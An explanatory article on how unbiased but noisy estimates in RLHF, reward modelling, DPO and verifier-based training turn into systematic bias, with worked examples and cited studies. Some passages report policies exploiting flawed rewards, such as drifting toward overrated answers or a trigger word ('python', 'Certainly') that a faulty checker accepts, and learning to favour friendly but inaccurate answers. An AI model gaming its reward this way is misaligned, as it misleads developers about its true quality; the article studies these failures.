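# How estimation noise becomes systematic bias in alignment training

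## How preference training works and where it relies on estimates

In preference training, developers adjust a language model towards answers that people judge to be better. This stage follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually a round of training to imitate good example answers. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was used to train the first ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, with updates up to November 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training. Recent post-training methods add much more reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and several developers finish by distilling a set of specialist models into one.

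Nearly every quantity that guides preference training is an estimate, because no one can directly observe how good an answer is or list every answer a model might give. Even when the errors in these estimates average out to zero, they often bias training, because training applies nonlinear functions to the estimates (the resulting shift is the Jensen gap) or keeps only the largest of them. Identifying where this can happen requires knowing which quantities the pipeline estimates and what data each estimate comes from.

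### Estimators, variance and being right on average

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. Call these the short answer and the long answer. Suppose that 70% of all the people who might serve as judges prefer the long one. (That figure is invented, as are the scores and probabilities attached to this example from here on.)

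The *expectation* of a random quantity is the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. The *variance* measures scatter as the average squared distance from the expectation, and its square root is the standard deviation. An *estimator* is a rule for turning data into a guess at an unknown quantity. It is *unbiased* if the expectation of the guess equals that quantity.

Suppose 70% of judges prefer the longer of two answers, and a developer estimates that fraction by asking ten judges chosen at random. The estimator is unbiased because its expected value is 0.7. Its standard deviation is about 0.14, so a result of 0.6 or 0.8 would be ordinary. If the developer asks only one judge, the result is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. The estimator is still unbiased, but its variance is ten times larger and no single result is near 0.7. An unbiased estimator is correct on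 average over many repetitions, but any particular estimate may be far off.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn choices into scores they mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a numerical score and assumes that

P(long preferred to short) = σ(score of long − score of short), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

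The difference in the brackets is the score gap, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 corresponds to a 50% chance, a gap of 0.85 to the 70% in the example, and a gap of 2 to 88%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, and the scores have no natural zero.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about judges. Each answer has a fixed true score. Each judge adds a personal error to each score and picks the answer with the higher total, so all the randomness comes from which judge is asked. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. A Gaussian distribution instead gives Thurstone's older model, which has a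 slightly different S-curve.

The reward model is a network that predicts these scores from text. Developers usually take an existing language model, replace its output layer with one that yields a single number, and train it to minimise the average over the dataset of

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer).

If the network scores the long answer 2 points higher and the judge also chose the long answer, the loss is 0.13. If the judge chose the short answer, the loss is 2.13. If the network scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69 whichever one the judge chose. Minimising the average loss is maximum-likelihood estimation, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Lambert points out that the logarithm has to be taken before averaging, because maximising the average log-probability of the choices is a different goal from maximising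 their average probability.

The reward model uses comparisons to estimate the true reward, which is the quality that developers care about, up to a constant. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public chatbot arena, where 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 matches per model on average. In a typical preference dataset, each answer takes part in only one comparison, so the 70% in the example would reach the training process as a single judge's verdict.

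No method could recover a separate score for every answer from so little data. The reward model instead predicts scores from features of the text, so a verdict on one answer also shifts the scores of similar answers. Liu and colleagues show that when the features are held fixed, training the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Sun and colleagues proved that a neural network's predicted preference probabilities converge on the true ones as comparisons accumulate, provided that the true probabilities vary smoothly enough with the features and training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss. Any finite dataset leaves some error, and once training stops, the reward model returns the same score, error included, whenever it is given the same answer.

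The judge can also be a language model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, it chooses between the answers according to written principles. This costs less than paying human judges, but the reward model then estimates the AI judge's preferences, which stand in for human ones.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers next train the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. A frozen copy from before this stage serves as the reference policy. The objective is to maximise

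expected reward − beta × KL(policy, reference).

The KL divergence is the expectation, over answers drawn from the policy, of log(policy probability / reference probability). It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Beta scales this penalty, so a small beta lets rewards move the policy further from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents a collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

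Both terms are expectations over every answer the policy could produce, which is far too many to enumerate. Training therefore samples some answers and averages. To improve the policy one needs the gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters, and this too has to come from samples. The device that makes it possible is the identity ∇p = p ∇log p. Applied to each answer's probability, it gives

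gradient of expected reward = expectation of [reward × ∇log(probability of the answer)].

The right-hand side is an expectation under the policy, so the average over sampled answers is an unbiased estimator of it. In effect, training raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward.

Without adjustment, this estimator has high variance. If every reward lies between 10 and 12, training strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled answer, and the useful information is in the small differences between those pushes. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, roughly the reward they would expect on that prompt, and use the remainder, called the advantage. This does not change the expected gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer it is subtracted from, because probabilities must sum to 1 and a uniform push on all answers cancels out. The baseline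 is also an estimate. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, trains a second network to predict it, while group-relative methods calculate it from the rewards of other answers sampled for the same prompt.

The KL penalty is also estimated from samples. The simplest estimate is the log-ratio of the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model assign to each sampled answer. This estimate can be negative, although the KL divergence cannot.

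### The policy that would maximise the objective

Sampling is needed to train towards the best policy, but a formula for that policy exists:

optimal probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward / beta) / Z.

Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numerator is the reference policy's probability of giving an answer, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Each additional beta of reward multiplies this factor by e, about 2.7. An answer that the reference policy would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

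Suppose the reference policy gives the short answer 80% of the time and the long one 20% of the time, and that their rewards are 0 and 2, respectively.

| Beta | Probability of the long answer | KL from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 23% | 0.003 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 93% | 1.27 |

At beta = 1, this policy has an expected reward of 1.30 and a penalty of 0.47, for a net of 0.82. Always giving the long answer would get the full reward of 2 but raise the penalty to 1.61, for a net of 0.39. Staying at the reference would give a net of 0.40.

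The proof is short. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the result from one algebraic identity, which for this objective reads, for any policy whatever:

expected reward − beta × KL(policy, reference) = beta × log Z − beta × KL(policy, optimum).

The term beta × log Z does not depend on the policy. The last term is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals the optimum, so no other policy does as well. The optimum has the form physicists call the Boltzmann distribution, and Dymetman traces its rediscovery in control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model training.

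The formula applies to any reward the developers supply. In practice they supply the reward model's score, so the optimum contains the exponential of an estimate. The formula also contains Z, a sum over every possible answer, and Rafailov and colleagues note that estimating it takes a lot of computation.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of Z by running the formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

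reward = beta × log(optimal probability / reference probability) + beta × log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. Putting what is left into the reward-model loss, with the policy under training in place of the optimum, yields the DPO loss:

−log σ( beta × [log-ratio of chosen answer − log-ratio of rejected answer] ),

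where an answer's log-ratio is log(policy probability / reference probability). Beta times the log-ratio acts as an implicit reward, and the policy doubles as its own reward model. There is no separate reward network, and no sampling of new answers during training.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Matching the judges' 70% preference requires an implicit score gap of 0.85. At a beta of 0.1, the log-ratios must differ by 8.5, so the odds of the long answer against the short one must rise by a factor of about 4,800. When answers run to many tokens (the word fragments from which models build text), this change can be spread over all of them, so the change to each token can be small.

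Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen). The weight is near 1 when the rejected answer has a much higher implicit reward than the chosen one, and near 0 when it has a much lower one. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. In their test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, but DPO has since been used to train much larger ones, including Llama 3 and Nemotron 4 340B.

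DPO uses the same comparisons as a reward model, with the same noise in the verdicts. It also uses the pair of log-ratios. With an ordinary language model, it can calculate these directly, one token at a time, instead of estimating them from samples.

### Best-of-n and automatic verifiers

A reward model can also improve answers without changing the policy. In best-of-n, the policy produces n answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If the policy gives the long answer 20% of the time and the reward model scores it higher, best-of-8 delivers it 83% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the eight answers is long. Rafailov and colleagues used n up to 128 in a dialogue task and found that the gains levelled off there. Rejection sampling fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers. Lambert reports that successful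 implementations draw 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Both methods estimate which of the n answers has the highest true reward, using n scores from one imperfect reward model.

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that returns 1 if an answer passes a check and 0 if it fails. In Lambert's examples, one verifier compares the final number in a response with 77, the sum of the primes below 20, and another runs generated code against unit tests. For the South African question, a script that searched for "Ramaphosa" would give the long answer 1 and the short answer 0. It would also give 1 to a sentence denying that Ramaphosa is president, so even a reward without noise is only as accurate as the check. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before with the verifier's output as the reward, though many developers of reasoning models turn off the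 KL penalty.

This removes most of the noise from the reward of a single answer. But training still depends on the policy's success rate on each prompt, which is estimated from a handful of sampled answers. Liu and colleagues identify the rarity of positive signals as the main statistical difficulty. If the policy solves a problem one time in a hundred, a batch of eight answers will contain no success about 92% of the time, and the estimated success rate will then be zero.

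## How noise with zero average becomes a bias

Suppose the true value of a quantity is 1, and an estimate of it, X, is 0 half the time and 2 the other half. The estimate is unbiased. If training needs the square of the true value, which is also 1, but uses the square of X, it gets 0 or 4, for an average of 2. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses this example to introduce Jensen's inequality, and notes that the average excess of 1 is exactly the variance of X. The errors of −1 and +1 no longer cancel after squaring, because the error of +1 becomes an excess of 3 while the error of −1 becomes a shortfall of only 1.

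### The Jensen gap

The Jensen gap of a function f applied to a noisy quantity X is the average of the function minus the function of the average:

Jensen gap = E[f(X)] − f(E[X]),

where E stands for expectation. Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906, gives its sign. The gap is zero or positive if f is convex (it bends upward, like a bowl), zero or negative if f is concave (it bends downward), and exactly zero if f is a straight line.

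The approximate size follows from a Taylor expansion, which replaces f near the mean μ = E[X] by a parabola:

f(X) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(X − μ) + ½ f″(μ)(X − μ)².

Now take the expectation of each term. The first is a constant. The second vanishes, because X − μ averages zero. In the third, the expectation of (X − μ)² is the variance. Subtracting f(μ) leaves

Jensen gap ≈ ½ × f″(μ) × variance of X.

The second derivative f″ measures curvature, so the gap is about half the curvature times the variance. For the square, f″ is 2 everywhere and the formula is exact. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (Mishra, 2026) also bounds the gap. If the curvature stays between a and b wherever X can fall, the gap lies between a/2 and b/2 times the variance. The approximation works when the curvature changes little over the range of the noise. Mishra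 warns that it can fail for the logarithm and the exponential, whose curvature varies by orders of magnitude, and for strongly skewed noise.

The table applies four functions to an estimate with a mean of 1, first with errors of ±0.5 and then with errors of ±1.

| Function | Curvature at 1 | Formula, X = 0.5 or 1.5 | True gap, X = 0.5 or 1.5 | True gap, X = 0 or 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
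| Square | 2 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +1 |
| Logarithm | −1 | −0.125 | −0.144 | minus infinity |
| Exponential | 2.72 | +0.34 | +0.35 | +1.48 |
| Larger of X and 1 | undefined | none | +0.25 | +0.5 |

The logarithm is concave, so noise makes the average logarithm too low. Its curvature at μ is −1/μ², so the same noise lowers the average logarithm more when the quantity is small. The gap in the last column is infinite because one of the two possible estimates is 0, whose logarithm is −∞. The same happens in practice whenever a few attempts at a hard problem all fail, because the estimated success rate is then 0.

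The exponential function is convex, so zero-average noise in its input makes its average output too high. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s, it multiplies the average by exactly e^(s²/2), which is about 1.65 for s = 1 and 7.4 for s = 2.

Taking a maximum also biases the result upward. Suppose one option is known to be worth 1, and the estimate for another, equally good option is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Picking the larger number gives 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, although neither option is worth more than 1. The curvature formula doesn't apply here because the function is two straight lines that meet at a corner, where the noise is centred. Halving the noise halves this bias, whereas it cuts the bias from squaring to a quarter. Rawat states the general rule that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is never less than the maximum of their expectations. The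 size of the difference depends on the number of options and how far apart their true values are.

Some functions curve upward in some places and downward in others, so the sign of the bias depends on where the noise falls. *Bounds on the Jensen Gap, and Implications for Mean-Concentrated Distributions* (2017) gives the example of the sine function, where noise symmetric about zero produces no bias, however large its variance. The logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model behaves similarly. At a score gap of 0, symmetric noise leaves the average probability at 50%. At a score gap of 2, noise of plus or minus 1 lowers the average probability from 88% to 84%, and at a score gap of −2 the same noise raises it from 12% to 16%.

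### Why more training examples do not help

Averaging over a larger training set reduces scatter but does not shrink a Jensen gap. Suppose each training example has its own squared estimate, as before, but now the estimate is averaged from M draws of X before squaring. This divides the variance by M, so the expected square is 1 + 1/M, which is 1/M above the true value. A million examples with one draw each give an average very close to 2. Ten thousand examples with 100 draws each use the same total number of draws and give an average close to 1.01.

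In *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators*, Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2017) analysed the general case of an outer average over a nonlinear function of an inner average. For smooth functions, the leading term of their bound on the bias is the largest curvature times the variance of an inner draw, divided by 2M, and does not depend on N. They found that, for a fixed total number of draws, convergence is fastest when N grows as the square of M, as in the design with 10,000 examples and 100 draws. Even then, the mean squared error falls only as the total number of draws to the power −2/3, compared with −1 for an ordinary average.

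They also identify two cases where the problem doesn't arise. If the function is linear, one draw per example is enough. If there are only finitely many distinct inputs, all the draws for each input can be pooled and the function applied once to their average, so that M grows with N. This pooling isn't directly available for training prompts, even though the set of prompts is finite, because the policy changes between visits to a prompt and the answers sampled on earlier visits came from an older policy.

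In a well-known example from reinforcement learning, the gap changes what a system learns. Many algorithms train a value function, which predicts future reward from each state, by comparing its prediction at one state with the immediate reward plus the discounted prediction at the next state. The next state is random, and the data often contain only one sample of it. That sample gives an unbiased target but a biased estimate of the squared mismatch. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that the expected squared mismatch equals the true squared mismatch plus the squared discount factor times the variance of the next state's predicted value. Minimising this sum therefore favours value functions whose predictions vary too little across the possible next states. If the extra term were the same for every value function, it would raise the reported loss without changing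 which function is best.

### Errors with other causes

A Jensen gap needs an estimate that was right on average and a function that bends. Training can go wrong without either.

Some estimates are biased even before they pass through a nonlinear function. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors by automatic verifiers, cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model acting as verifier accepted 33.6% of incorrect answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. Neither sampling more answers nor removing every nonlinear function from the pipeline would change these average errors.

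Variance without bias is a different problem, because a noisy gradient still points in the right direction on average even though individual steps vary. Rawat illustrates the effect with a small machine-maintenance problem whose two true values are 5.34 and 4.31. A learning algorithm estimated them from 20,000 sampled transitions, repeated over 20 runs. With a constant step size of 0.05, the final error was 0.17, a limit set by the step size. Shrinking the steps in proportion to the number of visits to the power −0.7 reduced the error to 0.045. Shrinking them faster, as one over the number of visits, also guarantees eventual convergence, but the error was still 1.71 after 20,000 steps. Larger batches, better step sizes or more time reduce this kind of error, but they would not correct a biased gradient.

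An estimate can also have the right value and the wrong gradient. Suppose the policy gives the long answer with probability p, and a program estimates p by recording 1 when it sees a long answer and 0 when it sees a short one. The estimate is unbiased, and the derivative of p with respect to p is 1. But if the program differentiates the recorded number, it gets 0 every time, because a change in p affects how often a 1 turns up and leaves the 1 itself alone. No curved function is involved. The mistake is to ignore that the sampling distribution depends on the parameters too. The full gradient of an expectation, which Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write out for language-model training, has two terms:

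gradient of E[g(answer)] = E[∇g(answer)] + E[g(answer) × ∇log(probability of the answer)].

Automatic differentiation of a sampled value gives only the first term of the gradient. In the example with p, that term is zero, so the second term is the whole gradient. Tang and Munos (2025) found that several open-source projects had left the second term out of the KL penalty's gradient (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*).

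Conversely, Tang and Munos found that half the squared log-ratio is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its derivative averages to the correct gradient. The value and the gradient should therefore be checked for bias separately, because monitoring charts plot the value while training uses the gradient.

### Fresh and frozen noise

The effect of reward noise depends heavily on whether it is fresh or frozen. Fresh noise is error that is redrawn each time a quantity is estimated, as when a developer picks a new judge at random each time. Frozen noise is error fixed in a trained reward model, so scoring the same answer again does not change it. Fresh noise can average zero over repeated scores for one answer, but frozen noise can do so only over many different answers.

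Fresh noise is fairly harmless in a basic policy gradient because the gradient is linear in the reward. If each reward r carries an error e that averages zero and is independent of the answer, then

E[(r + e) × ∇log p] = E[r × ∇log p] + E[e] × E[∇log p] = E[r × ∇log p],

where p is the probability of the sampled answer. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved the corresponding result for sequences of actions. The expected gradient stays the same, and the noise adds a variance term that shrinks in proportion to the number of sampled trajectories.

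They then replaced the fresh noise with a fixed error for each state and action. The expected squared error of the gradient now consists of a variance, which falls as the number of trajectories grows, and the squared length of the gradient of the expected reward error, which does not depend on that number.

Suppose ten answers to a prompt are equally good, but a reward model overrates five of them by 1 and underrates the other five by 1, so its average error is zero. With no KL penalty, training shifts the policy's probability towards the overrated five until the average score has risen by 1, while the true reward stays the same. If the errors were instead drawn afresh for every sample, no answer would have a lasting advantage.

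Experiments with verifiers mostly support this. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems while randomly inverting the test results for whole groups of answers, with new errors drawn each time a problem appeared. At error rates up to 20%, the validation score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score without noise, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These are averages over a few runs, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, the score dropped substantially.

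On frozen errors, Gupta and Joshi describe controlled arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues. Random errors mostly delayed learning, but when the checker accepted any answer containing a trigger, the word "python", the share of problems solved on the first attempt fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a correct checker. When the trigger was instead an opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it at the start of training, so a frozen error on answers the model never gives may have no effect. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the average advantage was too small. An unreliable judge with a consistent leaning also combines the two kinds of noise, since its verdicts vary but their average for a given answer can still be wrong.

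Whether an error counts as fresh depends on what is repeated. The comparisons that train a reward model contain fresh noise, because a new set of judges would make different mistakes. Once the reward model has learned from one set, those mistakes stay fixed throughout the policy's training. Averaging over many reward models, each trained on new judgements, might remove them, but averaging over thousands of answers scored by the same model cannot.

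The linear argument also no longer applies once training includes a nonlinear step. Group-relative methods often divide each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, and many algorithms clip large updates. Plesner and colleagues compared four patterns of random error with the same 10% rate and the same expected reward. Inverting every result in a group exactly reverses its advantages, so the average advantage is still 80% of the correct one (90% minus 10%). Independent errors on single answers or tests also change the spread, so the average advantage is not simply scaled down. Qwen3 8B's best validation score was about 0.89 when errors applied to the whole group and about 0.86 when they applied to individual answers or tests, against 0.90 without noise. Some of these settings had only two runs. In results from Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when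 30% of rewards were flipped, although the simple theory predicts only slower learning.

### Bias that differs between answers

A bias changes which answer the policy favours only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when the difference between them depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. A bias that adds 3 to every answer's score on one prompt and 5 on another may mislead someone reading the average score, but it does not change the optimal policy.

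A Jensen gap can shift all scores equally or favour some answers over others. Suppose a method scores answers by the logarithm of an estimated quantity whose true value is 1 for both a short answer and a long one. If each estimate is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance, both scores are 0.14 too low on average, so the comparison is fair. If the long answer's estimate is instead 0.8 or 1.2, its score is only 0.02 too low on average, and it leads the short answer by 0.12 only because its estimate is less noisy. An exponential would put the short answer ahead on average, because noise raises the average score under a convex function and lowers it under a concave one such as the logarithm.

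The noise is unlikely to be equal across answers, since a reward model will have been trained on many comparisons resembling some answers and few resembling others. Even equal noise can produce unequal bias. If the true quantities were 1 and 2, the logarithm's gap would be about four times larger for the smaller one.

Verifier errors are a case where most of the bias is constant. Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. With the error rates of the language-model verifier on MATH-500, a wrong answer receives an average reward of 0.336 and a correct one 0.838. Gupta and Joshi point out that the baseline removes the part common to both, here 0.336. The remaining difference is 0.502, whereas it would be 1 with an error-free verifier. In general, the difference is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and as long as it is positive, correct answers still receive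 a higher average reward than wrong ones.

The shrunken signal still changes the optimal policy when there is a KL penalty, because that policy depends on reward divided by beta. Halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling beta. In the earlier example, where the long answer had a reward of 2 and beta was 1, halving the rewards would lower the long answer's optimal probability from 65% to 40%. This is consistent with Gupta and Joshi's review, which reports that random errors mostly slow learning but also lower final accuracy when there is a KL penalty.

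## Noise in the judgements that train a reward model

Judges misread answers, get tired and overlook errors they would have caught with more time. Even if these lapses favour neither answer on average, the noise they add to judges' impressions consistently makes the reward model's fitted score gap between two answers smaller than the true gap.

### Why noisy impressions shrink the score gap

Suppose hurried judges misjudge the score gap by a random error that averages zero. As in the earlier example of noise in the logistic function's input, this pulls preference rates towards one half. At a true gap of 2, errors of plus or minus 2 lower the rate from 88% to 74%, because the logistic curve is flatter above that gap than below it. The reward model learns only from the judges' choices, so it fits the smaller gap that matches the lower rate.

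Replacing the logistic curve with a Gaussian one gives a simple formula for the shrinkage. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The curve Φ(kz) has the same slope at zero as σ(z) when k² = π/8, and the two curves never differ by more than 0.02. If the judge's error is Gaussian with variance v, it combines with the Gaussian variable behind Φ into a single one with a larger spread. The average of Φ(k × (gap + error)) is therefore exactly Φ(k × gap / √(1 + k²v)). Converting back to the logistic curve gives

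fitted gap ≈ true gap / √(1 + πv/8).

If the true gap is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the variance v is 4 and the true gap is divided by 1.60. The preference rate falls from 88% to 78%, and the fitted gap is about 1.25. Exact numerical averaging gives a fitted gap of 1.24.

This bias arises because the noise enters before the choice. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that random variation in the recorded label is harmless if the label is right on average. The training loss is linear in the label, so swapping in labels with the same average doesn't change the expected loss. They compare this to a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Noise in the impression, however, changes the average label, from 0.88 to 0.78.

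They also propose letting judges give graded labels, where "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer that answer. Graded labels carry more information per comparison, which reduces variance. But they would not undo the shrinkage if hurried judges' labels still averaged 0.78.

The 78% rate is correct for hurried judges and is an error only if the developer wants to estimate what the same people would choose after careful thought, in which case it is too low.

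### When the shrinkage is harmless

If every comparison contains the same amount of symmetric noise, the answers keep their order, because a larger true gap still produces a higher preference rate. The fitted scores are roughly the true scores divided by a constant. Like the shrinkage from verifier errors, this has the same effect as raising beta. If the constant is 1.6 and beta is 1, lowering beta to 0.62 would restore the original optimal policy. Developers who choose beta by testing the resulting policies would compensate for the shrinkage without measuring it.

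*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) models uncertain judges by dividing every true gap by the same number, so the shrinkage is exactly uniform, but with Gaussian noise it is only approximately uniform. At a standard deviation of 2, a true gap of 6 yields a fitted gap of 4.24, whereas the uniform-shrinkage formula predicts 3.74.

### When some comparisons are noisier than others

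Suppose accuracy adds 2 points to an answer's true reward and friendliness adds 1.5. An accurate but blunt answer should beat a friendly but inaccurate one by 0.5. Judges notice friendliness easily but struggle to check facts, so comparisons that involve accuracy contain noise with a standard deviation of 2. From pairs that differ in only one of the two qualities, the reward model learns that accuracy is worth 1.24 and friendliness 1.5. It therefore scores the friendly, inaccurate answer 0.26 higher.

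If the reference policy gives these two answers equally often and beta is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the accurate answer 99% of the time under the true rewards but 7% of the time under the fitted rewards. Lowering beta makes this worse because the policy follows the wrong ranking more closely.

Direct comparisons between the accurate, blunt answer and the friendly, inaccurate one would help, since most judges would still choose the accurate one. If a third of the data were such comparisons, the fitted model would score the accurate answer higher, but by less than 0.2. No one set of values for accuracy and friendliness can match all the preference rates, so the fit is a compromise that depends on how often each kind of comparison appears.

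Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, showed that such a compromise can reverse a ranking even when most judgements of each pair are correct. In one version of the example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Judges pay different amounts of attention to each pair, which multiplies the true gap by 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C, and 2 for B against C. As a result, 60% of judgements prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B's frequent wins over C raise its score above A's, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

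A set of scores can reproduce these preference rates only if the fitted gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C. Here the first two sum to 2.4 and the third is 0.4. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on the public Chatbot Arena. These inconsistencies accounted for 4.2% of the squared log-odds, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The effect is small, and uneven attention may not be the cause, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can also create inconsistencies.

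When judges split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good or the judges may have missed an important difference. Their choices alone do not distinguish these cases. Xing points out that the second case is especially worrying for alignment, where a harmful flaw may be hard to spot. When attention is low, the information in each comparison is proportional to the square of the attention, so if attention halves, developers need about four times as many comparisons to establish which answer is better.

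Noise can also differ between judges. If half of them choose carefully and the other half at random, a true gap of 2 produces a preference rate of 69% and a fitted gap of 0.80. If careful judges handle most of the coding questions and careless ones most of the medical questions, the medical gaps shrink more. One remedy, from a model by Jin and colleagues that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) adopts, multiplies the score gap by a separate reliability for each judge:

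P(judge u prefers i to j) = σ(reliability of u × (score of i − score of j)).

Estimating each judge's reliability allows less reliable judges to have less influence on the scores. This requires records of who made each choice, which the standard training objective does not use. It also assumes that all judges share one set of true scores, so a careful judge with minority tastes can look unreliable. *PEBS* (2026) describes a related problem: pooled training fits an average judge who may not resemble any real one. Its method calibrates the reward model separately for each judge and pulls the individual calibrations towards a common one.

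Neither averaging nor rescaling removes an error that most judges share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers judges whose working conditions consistently bias their choices on certain kinds of prompt. The reward model is likely to learn the resulting preference as if it were part of the true reward. Checking whether the gaps add up may not reveal the error, because, as Xing notes, a constant liking for a familiar format fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

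### Choices recorded the wrong way round

A judge can also form a sound preference and then record the wrong one, for example by clicking the wrong button. If this happens with probability f whichever answer the judge prefers, and p is the true preference rate, then

recorded rate = (1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f) × p.

The recorded rate is linear in p, but the fitted gap, log(rate / (1 − rate)), is not. Random flips therefore shrink large gaps much more than small ones. The table compares random flips with Gaussian noise in the judge's impression.

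| True gap | True preference rate | Fitted gap, impression noise with standard deviation 2 | Fitted gap, 20% random flips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.62 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 4.24 | 1.38 |

With 20% of judgements flipped, the recorded rate cannot exceed 80%, so no fitted gap can exceed 1.39. The order stays the same, but no single change to beta restores the true gaps. Lowering beta enough to correct the gap of 2 would leave the gap of 6 acting like one of 2.8, so a serious flaw would count for only slightly more than a moderate one.

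### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rate is known, developers can construct a loss that averages to the one they would have had without flips. Let L be the loss from taking the recorded choice at face value and R the loss from reversing it, and try the combination aL + bR. When the record is correct, L is the clean loss C and R is the loss D for the opposite choice. When the record is wrong, L and R swap values. The average is

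[(1 − f)a + fb] × C + [fa + (1 − f)b] × D.

For this to equal C, the first bracket must be 1 and the second 0. Solving the two equations gives a = (1 − f)/(1 − 2f) and b = −f/(1 − 2f), so

corrected loss = [(1 − f) × L − f × R] / (1 − 2f).

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, introduced this correction for DPO and showed that it also works for reward models. At a flip rate f of 20%, the corrected loss is 1.33L − 0.33R. Their bound on the learned policy's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f), so keeping the same accuracy takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as much data, which is 2.8 times at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

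The minus sign also lets the corrected loss on a single recorded pair fall without limit as the model grows more confident in the recorded choice. The correction works when many similar pairs constrain one another, but a network that can memorise individual pairs may push their reward gaps towards infinity.

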